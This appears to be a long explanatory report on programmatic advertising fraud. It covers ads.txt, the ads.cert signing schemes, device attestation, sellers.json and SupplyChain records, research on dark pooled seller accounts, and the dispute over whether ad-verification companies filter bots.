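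| Platform | Apps in the store | Apps with a file | App IDs malformed, unidentified or fraudulent | Invalid traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fire TV | 116,000 | 18,000 | 52% | 15% |
| Roku | 53,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 16% |
| Apple TV | 26,000 | 3,000 | 69% | – |
| LG | 7,000 | 2,000 | 85% | 40% |
| Samsung | 6,000 | 1,000 | 56% | 36% |

Only about 18% of these apps have a file, but many of the others may carry no ads. The app ID column is more worrying, because a buyer can't check a seller against an app it can't identify. LG has the largest share of apps with files and also the most invalid traffic. With so few platforms, that could easily be chance, but it fits the lesson from the newspaper's bots that a site or app can list its sellers correctly and still have a fake audience.

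### Gannett declared the wrong pages for nine months

Ads.txt relies on the bid request naming the right website. From May 2021 to March 2022, code on Gannett's websites mistakenly gave ad exchanges the address of a different page from the one the reader had open. Gannett owns *USA Today* and several hundred local American newspapers. The independent researcher Braedon Vickers discovered the error, and Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* traced where the wrong addresses went.

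In one case, a reader opened a *USA Today* article about the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, but the ad request identified the page as a 2016 article about Maryland restaurants on the *Wisconsin State Farmer* website. Adalytics examined more than 1,600 page views and found none with the correct page address. The domain was also wrong in 86% of them.

The exchanges PubMatic and Index Exchange put the false domain into the ads they returned, including the code that reports to buyers where an ad ran. Requests to OpenX and Amazon carried the correct address. Requests to Yahoo and Xandr carried no page address from the publisher, and Adalytics suggests that these exchanges may have stopped publishers from declaring one. Bidders on the mislabelled space included The Trade Desk and Google's buying platform, and the advertisers they bid for included Nike and Procter & Gamble. TAG had given many of the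 companies involved an anti-fraud certification.

Gannett almost certainly did not intend to cheat anyone, since it gained nothing obvious from swapping one of its newspapers for another. Adalytics also worked only from data visible in a browser, so it couldn't rule out that companies noticed the error and corrected the bills. But the mistake lasted nine months, even though simply comparing two addresses would have revealed it. Ads.txt was unlikely to catch it, because websites with the same owner often list the same accounts. A seller authorised to sell *USA Today* would probably have been listed in the *State Farmer*'s file as well.

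### The first version of ads.cert signed the request itself

In the Leeds example, the reseller that owns account 7725 could invent a million impressions on the newspaper's website. Its account is in the newspaper's ads.txt file, so the requests would pass the ads.txt check and Southbid would pay it. IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.cert v1.0* (2018) was designed mainly to prevent this kind of fraud. Neal Richter, who co-wrote it, compared ads.txt to checking that a shop is an authorised Rolex dealer, and ads.cert to checking that the watch is real, according to AdMonsters' *What Is Ads.cert*.

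The method comes from email, where a sender's server signs messages so that the recipient can detect forgeries. The newspaper generates a private key, a random 256-bit number *d*. It uses this to compute a public key *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times by the curve's rules. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but no one knows a practical way to recover *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer. The newspaper keeps *d* secret and posts *Q* on its website in a file called ads-cert.1.txt.

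When a reader opens a page, the newspaper's ad server writes the main facts about the impression as a line of text, such as this one from the specification:

`domain=newsite.com&ft=d&tid=ABC7E92FBD6A`

Here "ft=d" means a display ad, and "tid" is a unique number for the transaction. The line can also include the time, the visitor's IP address, the device's ID, the browser and the visitor's privacy choices. The server signs the line with the private key and adds the signature to the bid request, along with a list of the signed fields. The buying platform rebuilds the line from the request and checks the signature with the public key. If a reseller has changed the domain or the IP address, the check fails.

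A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the newspaper's key approved those details and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the details are true. If the visitor is a bot, the newspaper's server will still sign the request. IAB Tech Lab lists bots among the frauds that the standard does not address, along with selling one impression twice and showing the ad somewhere other than the space offered. Gannett's error might also have passed the signature check if a single system had held the keys for all its newspapers.

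A fraudster could also misuse genuine signatures. An exchange could copy a signed request, send it out again and direct the winning ad to a worse website. Buyers can limit this by rejecting old requests and looking for repeated transaction numbers. A fraudster could instead load the newspaper's page in a hidden frame on his own site, and the newspaper's server would then produce real signatures for readers it never had.

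### Why publishers did not adopt it

IAB Tech Lab expected companies to start testing signed requests in early 2019. In the third quarter of 2020, Ziaei wrote in *Ads.cert*, a column for AdExchanger, that the standard was still "on the sidelines".

The main obstacle to adopting ads.cert was that it required OpenRTB 3.0, a new version of the auction message format that was incompatible with older ones. For signing to work, a publisher's exchanges and their buyers had to change their systems too, and every intermediary had to pass the signed details along unchanged. When IAB Tech Lab declared OpenRTB 3.0 ready for use, it left signed requests in beta (Derke, *OpenMedia specs, including OpenRTB 3.0 Finalized and Ready for Adoption*), which gave cautious companies another reason to wait.

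Ziaei blamed a second problem on the lack of good measurements. Large companies wanted to know what they would gain from fighting fraud before they paid for new systems, but nobody could tell them how much each type of fraud cost. The industry was therefore waiting for information that signed requests would have helped to produce.

Ads.txt had probably also reduced the benefit of signing. Once buyers rejected unlisted accounts, signatures mainly added protection against dishonest companies that a publisher had chosen to list. Such companies are a real risk, especially for a publisher that lists 3,000 resellers, but a publisher can reduce that risk for free by deleting most resellers from its ads.txt file.

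### The second version identifies the sender

IAB Tech Lab announced a different design in 2021 and published the *ads.cert Authenticated Connections Protocol Specification* in January 2022, with project leaders from Google and Index Exchange. This version works with existing systems and was aimed first at streaming television.

Many streaming services insert ads into the video on their own servers so the video doesn't pause while an ad loads. The request for an ad then comes from a data centre, even when a real person is watching. As a result, a data-centre address, which had helped expose Methbot-style fraud, no longer meant that the viewer was fake. Shailley Singh of IAB Tech Lab told The Drum (2021) that most requests between servers do not clearly identify the company that sends them, so a fraudster's server can pass for a legitimate one.

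*Authentic Connections* (Lopez and Sell, 2023) describes how ads.cert authenticates messages between companies. Each company publishes a public key in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of domain names. Suppose a streaming service has private key *a* and public key *aG*, and an exchange has *b* and *bG*. Each multiplies the other's public key by its own private key, and both get the same secret, *abG*. The service uses the secret to compute a short code for each message, and the exchange repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the message came from the service and nobody altered it.

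The exchange could have produced the same code itself, so it can't use the code to prove to anyone else what the service sent. IAB Tech Lab intended this, and its design principles rule out a cryptographic record of what consumers or businesses did. The choice protects privacy but makes the codes much less useful to an auditor investigating a fraud a year later. The same trade-off matters for signed requests from shopping agents.

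The second version also covers only one connection at a time. If the Leeds impression passes through two resellers and an exchange, the buying platform can confirm that the exchange sent the request, but not that the newspaper did. A company can also identify itself truthfully while lying about everything else. Zhukov's Media Methane was a real company with real contracts, so it could have published a key and authenticated every one of Methbot's requests as its own.

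Adoption of ads.cert was still slow in January 2023, according to Lopez and Sell, whose employer, HUMAN Security, supports the standard. In February 2024, two years after the specification came out, IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.Cert* page still described it as "ready for adoption". Neither source gives a number of users, but both descriptions suggest that the standard had not been widely adopted.

| | Ads.txt | Ads.cert, first version | Ads.cert, second version |
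|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the seller | Write a text file and keep it up to date | Sign every impression and replace keys about every 90 days | Publish a key and authenticate messages between servers |
| Who else must change | Buyers, who must filter | Every company in the chain | The company at the other end |
| What a pass proves | The account may sell this publisher's space | The publisher's key approved these details | The named company sent this message |
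| What still gets through | Bots and a listed reseller's inventions | Bots and some copied requests | Bots and false details from a real company |

A publisher that posted an ads.txt file could benefit the same day from any buyer that checked it, even if no other publisher took part. With the first version of ads.cert, a publisher would have borne the expense of signing ad requests, but nobody would have read the signatures until the rest of the supply chain adopted the standard too. Google's default then added a penalty for publishers that ignored ads.txt, but there was no comparable penalty for ignoring ads.cert. The adagents.json file, which lists permissions for AI agents that sell advertising, follows the ads.txt model.

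### Asking the television to prove that it is real

Neither standard tells a buyer whether the device in a request is a real television. In late 2025 IAB Tech Lab released device attestation, in which the manufacturer vouches for the device. Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing* sets out the steps:

1. The streaming app shows an ad and contacts a verification company.
2. The verification company tells the app to ask the device for proof.
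3. The device gets a token, a short piece of data that is hard to forge, from an approved issuer.
4. The app passes the token to the verification company, which checks it.

The token does not reveal who owns the device. Companies run the check after the advertiser has bought the impression, because checking earlier would slow down the stream, and they are supposed to check only a sample of ads. The check therefore can't stop an individual fake sale, but it can show that an unusually large share of one seller's televisions failed the check. Buyers can then stop dealing with that seller.

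Apple and Amazon supported attestation at launch, while Samsung, Roku, Vizio and LG did not. The Media Rating Council, which accredits audience measurement in the United States, encourages companies to use attestation but does not require it, according to AdExchanger's *CTV Manufacturers Have A New Tool For Catching Spoofed Devices*. The council, IAB Tech Lab and HUMAN all admitted they had no firm idea how common fake televisions were, so it will be hard to tell whether attestation reduces their number.

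The nearest thing to a result comes from Roku, whose own system, the Advertising Watermark, confirms that an ad request comes from a real Roku device. Roku and the verification company DoubleVerify reported a "marked reduction" in requests that imitated Roku devices since they began working together in 2023, according to TV Technology's *Roku, DoubleVerify Report Substantial Drop in Falsified Ad Impressions*. They gave no figure for the reduction, and both companies benefit from the claim. In Pixalate's data, Roku has much less invalid traffic than Samsung or LG, but so does Fire TV. Attestation had been available on Fire TV for only a few months and covered only a sample of ads, so something other than attestation must explain at least part of the difference.

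Attestation should help against operations such as BADBOX 3.0, which ran on uncertified Android boxes (Dhalluin, 2026, *40 billion fake ad requests a day*). Such a box could claim to be an Apple TV, but it should not be able to get Apple's token. But a fraudster with a few hundred genuine Fire TV sticks and no screens would pass, because Amazon would correctly confirm that the sticks are real. Attestation also depends on honest manufacturers, so it would offer little protection against boxes like Videostrong's, which, according to Rijo, recorded views of ads that nobody saw.

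## Naming the resellers in a chain with sellers.json

Sellers.json is a public file in which an ad exchange names the companies it pays. The SupplyChain object, included in each bid request, lists every company that will receive money for the impression. IAB Tech Lab introduced both in 2019 because ads.txt gives account numbers but not the names of the companies behind them. With all three records, a buyer can in principle trace its money back to the publisher. Researchers who tried this found many missing and false entries. They also found that a website can pass every check by using another publisher's account, a practice known as dark pooling.

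### What the two records contain

AdExchanger's *Meet Sellers.json* described the file as the inverse of ads.txt, because an exchange uses it to list the publishers and resellers that it sells for. The specification, IAB Tech Lab's *Sellers.json*, asks every exchange or reseller that appears in an ads.txt file or a SupplyChain object to post one on its own domain. Each entry gives a seller ID, the name and domain of the company that gets the money, and one of three types:

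- PUBLISHER means that the company owns the site or app and the exchange pays it directly.
- INTERMEDIARY means that the company sells space it does not own, or that the exchange does not pay it directly.
- BOTH means that the company sells its own space and other companies' space through one account.

A seller ID must not identify more than one company. A company can use the same ID for 200 websites, because the rule concerns who gets paid, not where the ads appear.

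An exchange may mark an entry as confidential and publish only its ID and type. *The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) counted 1.28 million IDs in Google's file in March 2023, 76% of them confidential. Google's *Identifying sellers through Sellers.json* explains that some publishers opened accounts in their own names and want privacy, and advises buyers not to base decisions on confidentiality. According to another Google help page, intermediaries are not confidential by default. The 76% is a share of accounts, and a hobby blog counts as much as a national newspaper, so unnamed sellers probably receive a much smaller share of the money.

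Each entry in the SupplyChain object, called a node, contains the domain of an exchange or reseller and the seller's ID there. According to PPC Land's *SupplyChain object*, a flag marked "complete" is a declaration that the list goes back to the owner of the site or app. The list leaves out companies that do not handle the money. For example, Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain Object* explains that a company managing a publisher's advertising does not appear if the money goes into the publisher's own account, even though the manager may be making all the decisions.

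### Checking each link

In the Leeds example, one route runs through a reseller that bundles local news sites and holds account 7725 at the exchange Southbid. Call the reseller Countywide, and suppose the newspaper has account 31 with it. The newspaper adds account 31 to its ads.txt file. A bid request for the match report then contains two nodes:

`countywide.example, 31`
`southbid.example, 7725`

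Improve Digital's *Sellers.json and SupplyChain*, an exchange's guide for resellers, lists the checks that buying platforms make. The shoe company's platform could apply them like this:

1. It looks up account 7725 in Southbid's sellers.json and finds Countywide, an intermediary. That matches the domain in the first node, so the two links join. If it had found some other company, part of the chain would be missing or false.
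2. It looks up account 31 in Countywide's sellers.json and finds the newspaper's owner, listed as a PUBLISHER. If the type were INTERMEDIARY, there would have to be another seller behind account 31, and the "complete" flag would be wrong.
3. It looks for both accounts in the newspaper's ads.txt file. Account 31 should be DIRECT and account 7725 should be RESELLER.

For a longer chain, the platform repeats the first step for each additional reseller.

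A failed check can be hard to interpret. If the newspaper's file lists account 31 as RESELLER, someone may have deleted the real first node to hide a company, or the newspaper may have typed the wrong word.

A pass also doesn't prove that an impression came through the sellers listed in its nodes, because nobody signs the nodes. Countywide could attach the same two nodes to impressions it had invented, and all three steps would succeed. But the buyer does learn who holds account 7725, which before 2019 it often knew only as a number. If the ads perform suspiciously badly, the buyer can now stop buying from Countywide on every exchange where Countywide has an account.

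### How a borrowed account passes

In a hypothetical example from Vekaria and colleagues, a fake sports-news site, fakesportsnews.example, borrows an account from the owner of sportsnews.example. The owner also uses the account for a subsidiary, nbanews.example, which the rules allow.

A request for space on the fake site looks legitimate. The site's own ads.txt file lists the account as DIRECT, the exchange's sellers.json lists it as a PUBLISHER, and the SupplyChain object has one node and is complete. The only oddity is that the domain in sellers.json differs from the site in the request, which is also true for the honest subsidiary.

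| Site in the request | Account type in its ads.txt | Owner in sellers.json | Real relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| sportsnews.example | DIRECT | sportsnews.example | The owner's main site |
| nbanews.example | DIRECT | sportsnews.example | Subsidiary |
| fakesportsnews.example | DIRECT | sportsnews.example | Unrelated, shares its revenue |

The buyer can see the first three columns but not the fourth. Companies dealing with AI agents that shared one credential would be in the same position.

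Papadogiannakis and colleagues point out that the fake site can also put the respectable site's name in its requests. This is ordinary domain spoofing, which ads.txt was supposed to stop. But the request passes because the account really is in the respectable site's ads.txt file, and now the domains match too.

A buyer that refused every shared ID would lose many honest sellers. In Vekaria and colleagues' data, such a ban would have hit about 6,700 groups of websites in which every site had the same owner and none was a known misinformation site. It would also have hit another 18,400 groups in which every site the researchers could trace had the same owner.

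In 2022, IAB Tech Lab tried to supply the missing information by adding an OWNERDOMAIN line to ads.txt. The line identifies the company that owns a site, so that a buyer can compare it with the domain in sellers.json (*Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide*, 2022). This helps nbanews.example show that it belongs to the account's owner. But fakesportsnews.example writes its own ads.txt file and could name the same owner, so the line is only useful against fraud if someone verifies it.

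Papadogiannakis and colleagues propose that exchanges use sellers.json to list every website that may use each publisher's ID, with a limit on the number of websites per ID. A fake site could not add itself to that list. However, exchanges would have more work, and Google currently uses an ID to identify the company it pays, not each of the company's sites.

### Nearly 80,000 shared accounts

In February 2022, Vekaria and colleagues downloaded the ads.txt files of about 20,000 popular websites and the sellers.json files of the companies listed in them. They also studied 669 misinformation sites, as examples of sites most advertisers would want to avoid. To compare compliance, they matched 251 of these with 251 ordinary sites of similar popularity.

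| Error in the site's ads.txt file | Ordinary sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an account DIRECT when the exchange lists an intermediary | 51% | 64% |
| Marks an account RESELLER when the exchange lists a publisher | 47% | 65% |
| Lists an account that is not in the exchange's sellers.json | 65% | 83% |

Misinformation sites made more errors, but ordinary sites made so many that an error is weak evidence about any particular site. A buyer that treated an unlisted account as a sign of fraud would suspect 65% of ordinary sites.

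The researchers counted two or more websites as a pool if they listed the same account at the same exchange. They found about 79,000 pools, with an average of 70 websites each and nearly 9,000 in the largest. Of the pools with a misinformation site, 85% included websites with different owners, compared with 41% of other pools.

The researchers think this supports the idea that misinformation sites launder their ad space through large, mixed pools. But size alone could explain much of the difference. A pool with thousands of members is more likely than a pool of three to include a misinformation site and to have more than one owner, even if nobody joined it to hide.

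The figure of 79,000 also comes only from files, and a website can list any account number it likes in its own ads.txt. To find out which pools were really in use, the researchers loaded each misinformation site twice in an automated browser and searched its ad traffic for known seller IDs. One site, Galactic Connection, sent Google's ad system an ID that belonged to Volcano Discovery, an unrelated website.

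The researchers confirmed the use of 297 pools on 38 exchanges. Of these, 203 were dark pools, meaning their members had different owners, and 15 had a single owner. The researchers could not classify the other 79 because those pools did not appear in the files they had collected. The count of 203 dark pools is a minimum, since the requests visible in a browser come mostly from winning bidders and some companies scramble their IDs.

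Many of the 203 pools used accounts belonging to other advertising companies that openly resell space, so not all of them were secret deals. Google's Multiple Customer Management programme, for example, lets one company sell for many publishers through its own account. The researchers linked 15 of the pools to this programme, and the companies in it served 27 misinformation sites. This seemed to break Google's content rules, but its public documents did not make clear whether Google or the managing company was supposed to check the sites. Advertisers are affected in much the same way whether a middleman is dishonest or careless.

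For about half of the 79,000 pools, the researchers could not find out who owned the shared account. In 20,900 cases the account was missing from the exchange's file, in 16,500 the owner was a company that should have had a public sellers.json file but didn't, and in about 3,400 the entry was confidential. On these figures, getting companies to publish complete files would help buyers far more than abolishing confidentiality.

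### Whether dark pools attract reputable brands

Vekaria and colleagues also looked at which companies' ads appeared on the misinformation sites. They visited each site ten times, clicked on the ads, and recorded 4,246 ads from 2,068 brands. They called a brand reputable if its website was among the 1,000 most popular in the world. Fifty-five brands qualified, including Nike, Microsoft and Harvard. More than half of the sites in a dark pool showed an ad from at least one of these brands, compared with less than a third of the other sites, a gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

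The paper concludes that dark pooling "significantly increases" the chance of such ads, but the data show only a correlation. A misinformation site with more visitors and more ad slots probably works with more exchanges. It would then show more brands of every kind and list more accounts, some of them probably shared. The researchers did not adjust for these differences. A better test would be to move some sites out of their pools and see whether the brands disappeared.

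The brands' replies give some reason to suspect a real effect. The researchers wrote to all 55 brands, and 11 replied. Eight said they had neither known about the ads nor intended them, and four said they used a brand-safety service, which is supposed to keep ads off such sites. One brand reported that the misinformation site did not appear in the logs from its buying platform. A buyer would see this if the request had named a different website, though a single case can't show how often that happens.

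### A search of seven million websites

Papadogiannakis and colleagues repeated the search on a much larger scale in February 2023. They tried almost 7 million websites and found ads.txt files on 456,971. They also defined a pool more strictly, counting only accounts that websites had marked DIRECT, because resellers are supposed to share their accounts among clients.

They still found 185,535 pools. The median pool had four websites, about what one would expect from publishers that own a few sites each. The mean was 122, because some pools were enormous. For instance, 42,412 websites claimed direct control of account 100141 at the ad network Conversant. According to Conversant's records, the account belongs to 33Across, a reseller. Resellers probably send their clients mislabeled lines to paste into ads.txt, since the owners of 42,000 websites are very unlikely to have agreed to make the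 same false claim.

To find out which pools were dark, the researchers looked up who had registered each website. Most registrations hide the owner, so they got names for only 3,981 sites, fewer than 1% of those with a file. Even among these, they found almost 15,000 pools with more than one owner. (A site can belong to many pools, because it usually lists many accounts.)

They call this a lower limit, and the true number could well be much higher because there were many owners they could not see. But their method treated any two different company names as two owners, so if a publisher had registered nbanews.example in its subsidiary's name, that would have counted as a dark pool. Some of the 15,000 are probably legitimate groups of websites under common ownership.

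According to the paper's abstract, earlier work underestimated dark pooling by a factor of 15. This factor refers to the average size of pools that contain a fake news site, which was 15 times larger in the paper's full data than among the 100,000 most popular websites. It does not measure the amount of fraud or the money advertisers lost.

The exchanges' own files had problems too. The sellers.json file of one network, Reklamstore, contained more than 25 entries for youtube.com, some under the names of individual YouTube channels and one under "fkt". Several people had registered facebook.com as their own website with another network, AdYouLike. Almost 10,000 domains were listed as intermediaries in various files but had no sellers.json file of their own, so a buyer could not trace a chain past them. Twenty-eight unrelated businesses, including model agencies and online shops, had posted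 copies of Google's file on their own sites, including Google's contact details.

Such errors help fraudsters even when they are unintentional. Mistakes are so common that buyers can hardly reject every chain containing one, and a deliberately false entry looks like another mistake.

### Shorter chains and disguised resellers

Every reseller takes a cut and is one more company to check, so buyers have good reason to prefer shorter chains. IAB Tech Lab's *Supply Chain Transparency (Ads.txt, App-Ads.txt, Sellers.json & Supply Chain Object)* (2020) mentions buying "as directly as possible" as one use of the SupplyChain object.

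Some large buying platforms moved in this direction early. Improve Digital told resellers that The Trade Desk used the two records as key factors in deciding how to bid. Improve Digital also said that Google's buying platform planned to block requests with missing or unauthorised nodes by the third quarter of 2021, and requests without any SupplyChain object by the end of that year. Such a rule gives resellers the same kind of incentive that Google's ads.txt filter gave publishers, because a reseller that stays anonymous loses sales. The AdExchanger column *Why Sellers.json Is Limited And How Supply Chain Objects Can Help* argued that every intermediary in the chain, not just the final buyer, should reject such requests.

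If buyers pay more for short chains, resellers have a reason to make their chains look short. According to Papadogiannakis and colleagues, advertisers tend to favour PUBLISHER accounts because no reseller is involved. A reseller that registers as a publisher therefore gets better treatment and hides the websites behind it.

The researchers looked for companies listed as publishers in one network's sellers.json and as intermediaries in another's. They excluded Yahoo and Amazon, because both companies do both jobs, and found 33 others. One of them, Kiosked, was listed as a publisher by 67 networks. Nearly 1,500 websites claimed direct control of an account that Yahoo had issued to Kiosked. Some of these entries may be clerical errors, but few of the companies corrected them. The number of such companies was 34 in July 2023 and 37 in October.

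The researchers estimated that such resellers' clients, which included 167 fake news sites and 19 piracy sites, could cost advertisers $5.3 million a year. They got this number by running 146 of the websites through Google's public revenue calculator. The estimate covers all the ad revenue those sites might earn, including from ads that advertisers would have bought anyway, so the disguise itself must cost advertisers less.

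The length of a chain is also a poor guide to honesty. The fake sports site's chain has one node, the minimum, while the Leeds newspaper's has two when it sells through Countywide. A buyer that looked only at length would choose the fake site.

### What resellers do for small publishers

The best argument for resellers is that many small publishers cannot sell without them. Bashir and colleagues found that large exchanges often require a minimum amount of traffic. In a diagram of dark pooling by Vekaria and colleagues, an honest site called okay.example has too few visitors for the exchange, so it sells through an intermediary that also accepts bad.example. If buyers dropped the intermediary, they would lose both sites.

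Resellers can also bring in bids from advertisers that the publisher's own exchanges would not have reached. This benefit is easy to overestimate because the same shoe company may bid for an impression through both Northbid and Countywide, giving the newspaper two bids from one customer. A publisher could measure the benefit by removing a reseller for a month and seeing how its total income changes.

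A reseller that accepts any website can undo an exchange's vetting. The exchange approves the reseller once, and the reseller then decides which websites to sell through its account. The reseller also earns more the more it sells.

The 2022 data suggest that some intermediaries vet much better than others. TownNews, which sells ads for local media, owned the accounts behind 313 pools, none of which contained a known misinformation site. JustPremium, which belongs to the advertising company GumGum, owned the accounts behind 337 pools, 84 of which contained at least one. TownNews probably had the easier job, since it is easy to tell whether a client is a local newspaper. Still, a buyer that refused all resellers would have lost TownNews's newspapers along with JustPremium's misinformation sites. Judging each reseller by its clients would take more work but do less harm to small publishers.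 Sellers.json makes this possible when the reseller's file is complete.

### Telling companies about their dark pools

Many companies may not know that they are in a dark pool. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) tested whether telling them would help. The researchers started from about 1,000 misinformation, piracy, phishing and similar websites. They identified 1,700 popular publishers that shared accounts with these sites, 644 ad networks that hosted the pools, and 635 advertisers whose ads had appeared on the sites.

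The study ran for nine months in three rounds, first with publishers, then networks, then advertisers, so that the researchers could tell whose actions had caused a change. In each round they randomly divided the companies into three groups. One received an email from the university. Another received an email carrying the branding of Check My Ads, an activist group known for publicly criticising companies that fund such sites. The third was not contacted until the study ended.

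About 1,500 recipients opened the email and 215 replied, but 147 of the replies were standard templates. Only 40 publishers, 18 networks and 10 advertisers wrote back about the problem itself.

The researchers measured the pools again four to five weeks after each round to see whether anyone had acted. They paired each company they had emailed with the company in the third group whose starting number was closest. They counted the emailed company as having fixed something if its number then fell by more than its partner's, or rose by less.

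| Who got the email | What the researchers counted | Did better than their partner | Average change compared with partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problem sites using their IDs | 54% | +2.9 |
| Ad networks | IDs they issued that were in dark pools | 82% | −0.7 |
| Ad networks | Their IDs at other networks that were in dark pools | 77% | +3.2 |
| Advertisers | Dark pools at the networks that showed their ads | 73% | +0.7 |

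The paper emphasises the first column of percentages and concludes that notifications are effective. The last column is much less encouraging, because three of the four measures have a plus sign, which means that the emailed companies ended up worse than their partners on average. Most pairs moved in the right direction, but a minority moved far enough in the wrong direction to outweigh them.

The percentages are also weaker evidence than they look. A company that ignored the email would count as a success if its matched partner got worse. The matching method lets one company serve as the partner for many others, so a few partners that got worse could produce many apparent successes. Even if the emails had no effect, the figure for publishers could have been close to 54% by chance.

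The result for the IDs that networks issued themselves is the most convincing, because it is the only one that improved on both measures. It also makes sense, since a network can withdraw an ID or move a publisher to a different one, while publishers have to ask someone else to do it. One publisher told the researchers, "I've always just included whatever lines that [AdX] tell us to add", where "AdX" stands for the name of an exchange. Another deleted the lines in question but did not know how to contact the networks and websites involved.

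One network replied that the report was wrong and that every site on the list was legitimate. Within hours, it edited its sellers.json file to show that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

IAB Tech Lab could send such warnings routinely. In 2021 it launched a service that lets publishers automatically check their ads.txt files against exchanges' sellers.json files, according to IAB UK's *IAB Tech Lab launches Supply Chain Validation service for publishers* (2021). Vekaria and colleagues note that IAB Tech Lab already downloads both kinds of file every day and records which companies own which. They suggest that it also load live pages to catch the pools actually in use, and that it concentrate on ad networks, which are far fewer than publishers and can change the accounts themselves.

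## The dispute over whether ad-verification companies stop bots

Ad-verification companies check whether ads ran where the buyer wanted and whether a real person could have seen them. Advertisers hire these companies partly because advertisers can't detect a fake audience from the public seller files. The best-known firms are DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security, which exposed Methbot when it was called White Ops.

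In *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (March 2025), Adalytics reported that ads had reached bots for years despite ad-verification companies' filters, and that some of the bots had openly identified themselves. DoubleVerify (2025) replied that it had detected the bots and removed them from its clients' billable counts. Both claims can be true, because a filter can miss a bot before the sale and catch it afterwards. It is much less clear how much money advertisers lost or got back.

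### How verification works

The simplest checks use lists. When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user agent, which names the browser and the device. The user agent of a legitimate bot, such as a search engine's crawler, names the bot. IAB Tech Lab publishes a list of valid browsers and a list of known bots, and a genuine visit should match the first and not the second. Verification companies also compare the visitor's IP address with a list of data-centre addresses from TAG, the industry's anti-fraud body.

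Lists can't catch a bot that identifies itself as Chrome and uses a home internet connection. To catch these bots, the companies look for suspicious behaviour, such as opening forty pages a minute without scrolling, and for technical traces, such as those of a headless browser, which loads pages without displaying them. Adalytics quotes marketing in which HUMAN cites up to 2,500 signals for each visit.

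Suppose the shoe company hires a verification company. There are three points at which it can catch a bot:

1. Before the bid, the buying platform looks up the visitor in a file or database of addresses, browsers and devices that the verification company has linked to bots. The platform can then decline to bid.
2. When the ad loads, the verification company's code inside it collects more details about the visitor. Some companies can blank out the ad at this point.
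3. Afterwards, the verification company marks suspected bots as invalid and leaves them out of the count of billable impressions. The shoe company can use that count to ask the platform for its money back.

The industry calls the first check "pre-bid" and the last "post-bid". In the pre-bid check, the verification company only advises. The platform may look up the IP address but ignore the user agent, or the advertiser may never have switched on the filter.

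### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The Media Rating Council, the American accreditation body, divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to find. Routine checks with lists or fixed rules can identify general invalid traffic, such as visits from a crawler that gives its own name. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, evidence from several sources or a lot of human work to identify. An example is the traffic from Methbot's servers, which used forged address records and simulated mouse movements.

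Neither definition depends on intent. In its reply to Adalytics, *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the Media Rating Council points out that some general invalid traffic is not benign. A harmless crawler is still invalid because no advertiser wants to pay to reach it, and the same rule can classify an AI agent as invalid even when it is shopping for a real customer. DoubleVerify, however, describes general invalid traffic as non-malicious and reserves "ad fraud" for the sophisticated kind. This difference in terms caused some of the quarrel that followed.

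### What accreditation and the TAG certificate test

The Media Rating Council's accreditation requires a yearly audit by independent accountants, who inspect a company's code, test its controls and check that it applies the lists of bots and data centres to live traffic. The company must apply the lists to every impression after the ad has loaded. Detecting sophisticated traffic is optional, and a company can earn accreditation for it without catching all of it. The Council thinks it very likely that a material amount goes undetected. Companies pay for their own audits, which according to Adalytics can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

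The Council also accredits pre-bid detection. In April 2025, DoubleVerify and HUMAN had this accreditation and IAS did not. The audit covers whether a company's files of suspected bots are accurate and available, but not what buying platforms do with them. The Council also does not see anyone's bills.

TAG's "Certified Against Fraud" seal requires a company to filter 100% of the impressions and clicks that it handles for money, for both kinds of invalid traffic. The 100% is the share of traffic that goes through a filter, so a company can meet the requirement even if its filter misses bots. TAG also accepts filtering before or after the bid, so a certified company can show ads to bots and still comply, provided it later filters out the bot traffic it detects.

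### Three sets of known bot visits

In most tests of bot detection, nobody knows for certain which visitors are bots. Adalytics avoided this problem by using records from three web crawler operators, so every visit in the data came from a bot. The records covered more than two million websites over more than seven years.

| Bot | What it does | Does it declare itself? | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
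| HTTP Archive | Records how websites are built | Yes | Google's data centres |
| URLScan | Checks websites for security threats | Not by default | Data centres, and sometimes other connections |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Visits about seven million sites a month for "benign" purposes | No | Data centres, and sometimes home connections |

None of the three was trying to earn advertising money. Their records include the code of the ads they received, which shows which companies bought and sold each ad. Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands, as well as the US Navy and the Postal Service. HTTP Archive's bot received five versions of an ad for healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, a total of nearly 139,000 times.

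In October 2024, Google's buying platform showed this bot about 15 times as many ads as The Trade Desk's platform did. Adalytics warns that it did not adjust for the platforms' sizes, so the comparison is weak evidence of which platform had the better filter.

The sums in these examples are small. At $5 per thousand, 139,000 impressions would cost about $700. The finding matters because the bot was easy to recognise. IAB Tech Lab's list of known bots has included its user agent since 2013, and Google presumably knows the addresses of its own data centres. Basis Technologies, whose buying platform showed the bot no ads that October, told Adalytics that it enforced the list and blocked known data-centre addresses. Basis is a smaller platform, but its answer suggests that excluding declared bots takes no special skill.

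### How often one tool mistook bots for people

IAS sells publishers a tool that labels each visitor as valid or invalid, and the label appears in the page's code. The tool labelled URLScan's undeclared bot as human 77% of the time when it visited more than 1,200 websites between 2019 and 2024. It labelled HTTP Archive's declared bot as human 17% of the time between 2022 and 2024 according to Adalytics's summary, or 16% according to its detailed results.

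The errors with the declared bot were spread very unevenly. HTTP Archive's bot visited washingtonpost.com in each of 32 months, and the tool labelled it human in 22 of them. An error rate of 16% would give about five. The way that site used the tool may have kept the tool from applying the list. The labels could also conflict within a single visit. When URLScan opened a page on the Swiss site 20minuti.ch in March 2022, the page called the tool 57 times, and the tool returned "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

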